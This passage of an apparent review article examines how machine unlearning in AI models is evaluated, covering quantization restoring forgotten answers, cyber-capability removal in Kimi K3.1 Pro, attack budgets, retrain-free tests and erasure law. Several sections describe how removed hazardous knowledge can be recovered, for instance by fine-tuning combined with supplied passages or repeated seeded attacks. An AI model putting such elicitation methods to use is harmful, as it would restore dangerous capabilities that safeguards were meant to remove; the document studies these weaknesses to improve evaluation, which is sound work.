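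In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to unlearn a tenth of TOFU, changing only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Rounding the adapter to 4 bits raised accuracy on the questions to be forgotten from 2.8 to 26.2% after unlearning with gradient ascent and from 0.8 to 15.1% after unlearning with GradDiff, while accuracy on retained questions hardly changed. The effect disappeared when they merged the adapter into the main model before rounding, so it depends on how the developer stores the model.

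The comparison with 8 bits is less convincing. Khan and Sohel call 8-bit rounding harmless because forget accuracy was zero for every procedure afterward. But NPO had left forget accuracy at 63.6% before the rounding. If the rounding had barely changed the model, the score should have stayed near 63.6%, so something in that test probably damaged the answers.

Their results also vary with the seed. They required forget accuracy of at most 5% at every precision. With SalUn, the 4-bit results from three seeds were 4.4, 5.5 and 5.6%, so one model passed and two failed despite their similar scores. Their own procedure passed with all three seeds, but its accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to still answer was below 5%, compared with about 52% after gradient ascent.

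To test a data claim, a tester would also have to quantize several retrained models. These models may answer some TOFU questions correctly, so part of a rise from 2.8% to 26.2% could come from undoing excessive forgetting and returning to the level that retraining would give.

### Skills are harder to separate than facts

The independent-facts design does not work for most skills. Someone who practises half of a set of programming problems gets better at the other half, whether or not they could program before. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover such capabilities. If models without the skill are available, a tester can still compare learning speeds, as Lee and colleagues did for Korean and arithmetic.

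Removing the examples that teach a skill most directly may not remove the skill, because a model can build it from related abilities. For example, a model that can read code, find mistakes and write programs already has much of what it needs to exploit a security flaw.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain over Kimi K3.

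AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities. The scores support this claim, which is weaker than a claim of removal, but they do not show where the remaining 81% came from. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in later training, which included far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of the score could come from general improvement at coding or from any cyberattack material in the shared base. The predecessor is not a retrained reference either, because it differs from the new model in much more than the removed material.

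### A threshold and a budget

A claim that a model is safe to release is usually about what people can do with it, so it needs an absolute limit on the capability. It also needs a limit on effort, because with enough data and computation even a network with random weights can learn almost anything. One way to state the claim is

max score over all attacks with cost ≤ B is at most s*.

Here s* is the highest acceptable score and B is the budget for eliciting the capability. The budget has to cover fine-tuning data, computing time, prompts, software tools and the number of attempts. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. This is a useful bound, but a company or a government could easily afford such an attack.

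Matching a retrained model is not enough to support such a claim. Suppose the limit on the hacking test were 40%, and a model fully retrained without the cyberattack material still scored 81%. That model would satisfy the data claim but exceed the limit, and so would every unlearned model that matched it. Missing knowledge can also be supplied in the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked knowledge of biological threats but could answer questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, which an attacker could supply using a search tool.

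A model also doesn't need to match one that never saw the material in order to be safe. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, it resisted answering even with the passage in its prompt. This made it safer on that test, though less like a model that had never seen the material. Deeb and Roger likewise note that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with passages in the prompt defeated every defence in O'Brien and colleagues' study.

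The limit must also be based on an assessment of harm rather than an earlier model's score. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, so even a return to the predecessor's 33% on Moonshot's test would not by itself establish safety. K3 did not run arbitrary code in any of a separate, harder set of 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component. If those tasks were a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence), and a more determined attacker might do better.

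Unlike with a data claim, the training seed no longer matters once a model is released, because its weights are fixed. But an attacker can repeat an attack with different seeds and keep the best result. If the scores of repeated attacks have a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten will on average be about 4.6 points above their mean. A developer should therefore compare the limit with the best score within the budget, not with the average. The next model made with the same recipe needs its own test, because some skills appear in only some training runs.

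## Evidence when no retrained model can be made

Most of the tests so far need at least one retrained model. For a large language model, even one pretraining run may cost more than anyone will pay for a check, and an outsider may not have the training data. A tester can instead examine the unlearned model alone, predict what retraining would produce, plant known material before training, or retrain smaller models. Each substitute saves computation by relying on an assumption, and most make it harder to estimate how much retrained models vary with the seed.

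### Looking for dependence among outputs

In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test for image models that needs no retrained model. They reason that training examples all helped shape the same weights, so a model's outputs on them should be statistically dependent. Unseen examples had no effect on the weights, so the outputs on them should be independent.

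Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Take n pairs of observations (x_i, y_i). Let K be the table of similarities among the x's, with entries exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2σ²), and let L be the same table for the y's. Then

HSIC = Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

where H is the matrix that subtracts averages and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC is large if items with similar x's also tend to have similar y's, and close to zero if x and y are independent. With plain dot products as the similarities, CKA is the same quantity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

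The test has four steps:

1. Take a random subset of the forget set, split it into two halves, and record the model's outputs or internal features for each half.
2. Pair the pictures in one half with those in the other at random and calculate HSIC. Repeat this for 200 random pairings.
3. Do the same for a subset known to be in the training data and for one known not to be.
4. Call the first subset "out-of-training" if its 200 values are distributed more like those of the unseen subset.

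Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained models, five for each combination of dataset and network, using random forget sets of 5 to 20% of the training data. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of "in-training" verdicts that were correct with the share of in-training subsets that the test found. A perfect test scores 1, and calling every subset "in-training" scores 0.67. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, the scores for ResNet-18 were 0.88, 0.95 and 0.97 for subsets of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 pictures. For a simpler network they were 0.61, 0.66 and 0.82, so the test gave no useful result with 400 or 1,000 pictures. The test also worked poorly early in training.

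These subsets overlap, so they are not independent trials. A 5% forget set from CIFAR-10 has at most 2,500 pictures, so two random subsets of 2,000 share at least four fifths of their pictures on average.

Zhang and colleagues then tested unlearned models. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with a tenth of CIFAR-10 removed, using subsets of 1,000 images. Unroll is the gradient correction from *Unrolling SGD*.

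| Model | Forget accuracy | Subsets called out-of-training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 52.4% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 90.6% | 50.8% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 3.0% |

An "out-of-training" verdict is 29 times as likely after retraining as after Unroll, so it is good evidence against the kind of failure Unroll produces. But the verdict is almost equally likely after retraining and after random labels. The random-label models still classified 98.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 93.3% for retrained models (standard deviation between seeds: 0.45 points), so forget accuracy detects a mismatch that the new test mostly misses.

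The theory behind the test also has a gap. The proof that only training subsets produce dependence cancels several terms because pictures drawn from the two halves are independent once the weights are fixed, but the same step also cancels the term that was supposed to remain.

The random pairings suggest another explanation for the results. Averaged over all pairings, HSIC is approximately

(1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)/n,

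where k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities within each half and n is the number of pictures in each. Neither factor depends on any link between the halves. With 500 pictures in each half, an average similarity of 0.5 gives an HSIC of about 0.0005, and an average similarity of 0.6 gives about 0.0003. The test therefore mainly measures how spread out the features are. Training probably pushes the classes further apart for pictures the network has seen, which would explain why the test often works. An unlearning procedure could change this spread without removing the pictures' influence.

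The test assumes that a model trained on none of the forget set or the two reference subsets would behave similarly on all three. A random forget set meets this condition, but a forget set made up of one hospital's scans might not. The test also requires reliable records of which examples were in the training data.

The reference subsets pass through the same model, so they partly adjust for its seed, but one model is not enough to estimate how often genuine retraining would fail. The 87% for retrained models in the table had a standard deviation of 10 points across five seeds, and Zhang and colleagues could measure that variation only by retraining.

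### Predicting what retraining would produce

Data attribution estimates how each training example affects a model's outputs. If the estimates are accurate, a tester can predict a retrained model's answers and compare the unlearned model with the predictions. Georgiev and colleagues, who introduced the KL divergence of margins, predict the output on picture x as

original output on x − Σ β_i(x), summed over the forget set,

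where β_i(x) is the estimated effect of training example i. If the original margin is 3.0 and the forget set contains two examples with effects of 0.8 and 0.4, the predicted margin after retraining is 1.8. The formula assumes that the effects of the removed examples add up.

To estimate the effects, Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 networks on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear model to their outputs. Training this many networks can make sense when the network is small and there are many deletion requests, because the same estimates can be used for every forget set, but it doesn't help someone who cannot retrain even once. A method called TRAK reduced the computation a thousandfold but gave worse results.

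They also found that they could predict the result of removing random pictures using only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example. For forget sets of related pictures, they also needed each example's effect on the model's output for the other examples. An attribution method that does well on random deletions may therefore do worse on a realistic deletion request.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the effects without training on other subsets. They give every training example a weight of 1, fix all the random choices, and differentiate the final output through the entire training run. The derivative estimates how the output would change if each example's weight were slightly reduced, and they extrapolate to a weight of zero. Removed examples leave gaps in their old batches, which is one of the meanings of "the same seed" described earlier.

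When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed, as expected of a linear approximation.

For each output predicted, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training. Retraining once takes less and lets a developer test any output of that retrained model. The method is therefore most useful for predicting how each of many forget sets would affect a few outputs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for many outputs by measuring weighted combinations of them and estimating the individual effects.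 They tested this on a small image network and a 92-million-parameter language model. Each measurement still requires a pass back through the entire training run.

Fixing the seed also removes the variation that a tester needs to know about. If f is the output of a randomly seeded retrained model and f̂ is the prediction, the average squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. The second term is the variance between seeds, which no prediction from the data alone can remove. Ilyas and Engstrom make it zero by predicting the result for one seed. Repeating their calculation for many seeds would estimate the average and spread of the results, but each seed would need its own original training run.

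Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict the whole distribution. They train several models on the full data and estimate how removing an example would shift each one's weights. With N training examples, the influence-function version of the estimate is

θ_without ≈ θ_with + H⁻¹∇ℓ/N,

where ∇ℓ is the removed example's gradient and H now stands for the Hessian of the average loss. This is nearly the same correction as the Newton step in certified removal. The shifted models serve as approximate samples from the reference distribution.

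In a small regression task on the strength of concrete, these predicted models were closer to actual retrained models than the original models were, measured both by average outputs and by the distance between the distributions. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples whose removal changed the variance of an output but hardly changed its average, an effect that comparing averages would miss.

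Predictions of what deleting a single example will do often correlate poorly with results from a few retrained models. This may reflect noise in retraining more than errors in attribution. If removing one example shifts an output by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, a t-test needs about 1,570 models trained with the example and 1,570 trained without it to detect the shift 80% of the time.

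This approach can estimate seed variance without retraining if the developer has several original models. A developer with a single pretrained model can produce only one shifted model. Attribution is also not an independent check if the developer used the same predictions to guide the unlearning, because an error in them would affect the model and the test in the same way.

### Planting material before training

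A developer can plan for later tests by adding known texts to the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* for language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for small sets. They also removed matching documents from the rest of the data to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

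The texts assigned zero copies are a control group inside the same model. If a developer unlearns 100 planted biographies and compares them with 100 that were never planted, a clear difference must come from training or from the unlearning procedure, because the planted biographies were chosen at random. If there is no true difference, a membership AUC has a standard error of about 0.04. The tester should also run the comparison on the original model. The final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised texts planted only in the first quarter of training, so a procedure that did nothing would appear to have removed them.

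Wei and colleagues also trained matching models without the planted texts. These models are retrained references for a developer who unlearns all the planted texts together. But the main set has only one such model for each combination of size and corpus, so it can't be used to estimate the variance between seeds. Random assignment supports a conclusion about the model tested, but finding out whether the same procedure would work on a model with another seed requires more training runs.

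Planting many kinds of material in one run saves computation. *Train Once, Answer All* combined experiments on invented facts, poisoned data, watermarks and benchmark questions, with models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training three models, each with only one kind of planted material, and found that memorisation in these models closely matched memorisation in the combined model.

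Testers can also plant material during fine-tuning if the base model was never trained on it. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that TOFU's comparison with a reference model applies only to models fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) includes tests on Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so cannot have been trained on those invented authors before fine-tuning. A newer base model may have been pretrained on them.

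The main assumption is that planted material behaves like the material a developer wants to remove. Deeb and Roger found that random birthdays they had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. A developer could also tune a removal procedure until it worked on the planted texts. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some of the texts secret until the developer has finalized the procedure. Nothing can be planted in the pretraining data of a model that is already trained.

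### Extrapolating from smaller models

Small models require little enough computation to be retrained repeatedly. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens takes about a fortieth as much as one with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A tester can retrain small models of several sizes with many seeds and extrapolate the trend to the large model.

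In an invented example, retrained models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters answer 20, 26 and 32% of the questions about a forget set. Each roughly threefold increase in size adds six points, so a straight line fitted against the logarithm of size predicts about 43% at 8 billion parameters. If scores at each size have a standard deviation of two points between seeds, the prediction has a standard error of 4.3 points with one seed per size and 1.3 points with ten. These standard errors cover only variation between seeds and assume that the trend continues.

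A trend measured on small models may change at larger sizes. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter model did. If the retain set holds a few near-copies of a deleted passage, a large retrained model might therefore reproduce the passage even though no small one does. A tester who relied on the small models would wrongly conclude that a large unlearned model had failed because it reproduced the passage. Skills that appear abruptly as models grow are even harder to extrapolate.

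Seed variance is easy to estimate at small sizes, but the estimate may not hold at the large one. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. But in Jordan's fine-tuning experiments, the larger BERT model varied ten times as much as the smaller one. Testers can check the method by predicting the average and spread at the largest size they can afford to retrain, then training several models of that size. An accurate prediction makes extrapolating to the next size up more credible, but it gives much less support to a hundredfold jump.

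### Stating a proxy or making a weaker claim

Some researchers argue that retraining is an impractical standard for large models and that a model need only stop revealing the material. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of meeting a standard does not change what a claim of data removal means. They do not expect every study to retrain a frontier model, but they say a developer who cannot should name a proxy, justify it, and explain what it does and does not approximate. Otherwise, the developer should make a different claim, such as that the model does not disclose the material under stated tests.

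Besides small-scale retraining, they accept repeating only the fine-tuning stage, if the forget set was introduced at that stage, or using the strongest checkpoint saved before any training on the forget set. That checkpoint was also not trained on any of the retained data that came later, so a difference between it and the unlearned model could come from either the forget set or the missing retained data.

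Resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the forget set was introduced, and leaving that set out, gives a better reference. If the forget set entered only in the last tenth of training, ten continuations with different data orders take about as much compute as one full run. They show the variance from the later stage, but not from the starting weights or earlier data order. Developers can rarely use this method if they shuffled the forget set through the whole pretraining corpus.

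If another group has already pretrained suitable models on filtered data, those models can serve as a reference for a knowledge claim. Evidence about the process can support a data claim without any reference model.

### What the law requires

European law does not require a model to match retrained models. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, sets no technical test for whether a trained model still contains someone's data.

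In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

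This standard concerns a single model, so the strength of the attacks matters much more than the spread of retrained models. It also differs from the data claim, because a retrained model could fail it by memorising personal data about people who never asked for deletion, and an unlearned model could pass it even if its outputs differ from those of every retrained model.

Two courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model's weights contain copyrighted works. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could retrieve. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store the photographs. The courts applied different laws to different models and evidence, so the rulings do not directly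 contradict each other. Both were first-instance rulings and open to appeal.

Whether a model appears to contain a text can also depend on the measurement. Wei and colleagues tested Wikipedia passages planted four times in the smaller corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model had a significantly lower loss on them than on passages it had never seen, but was not significantly better at completing them word for word. Its completions were significantly better only for passages planted 16 times. A test of word-for-word extraction could therefore miss the passages planted four times, even though the model had learned from them.
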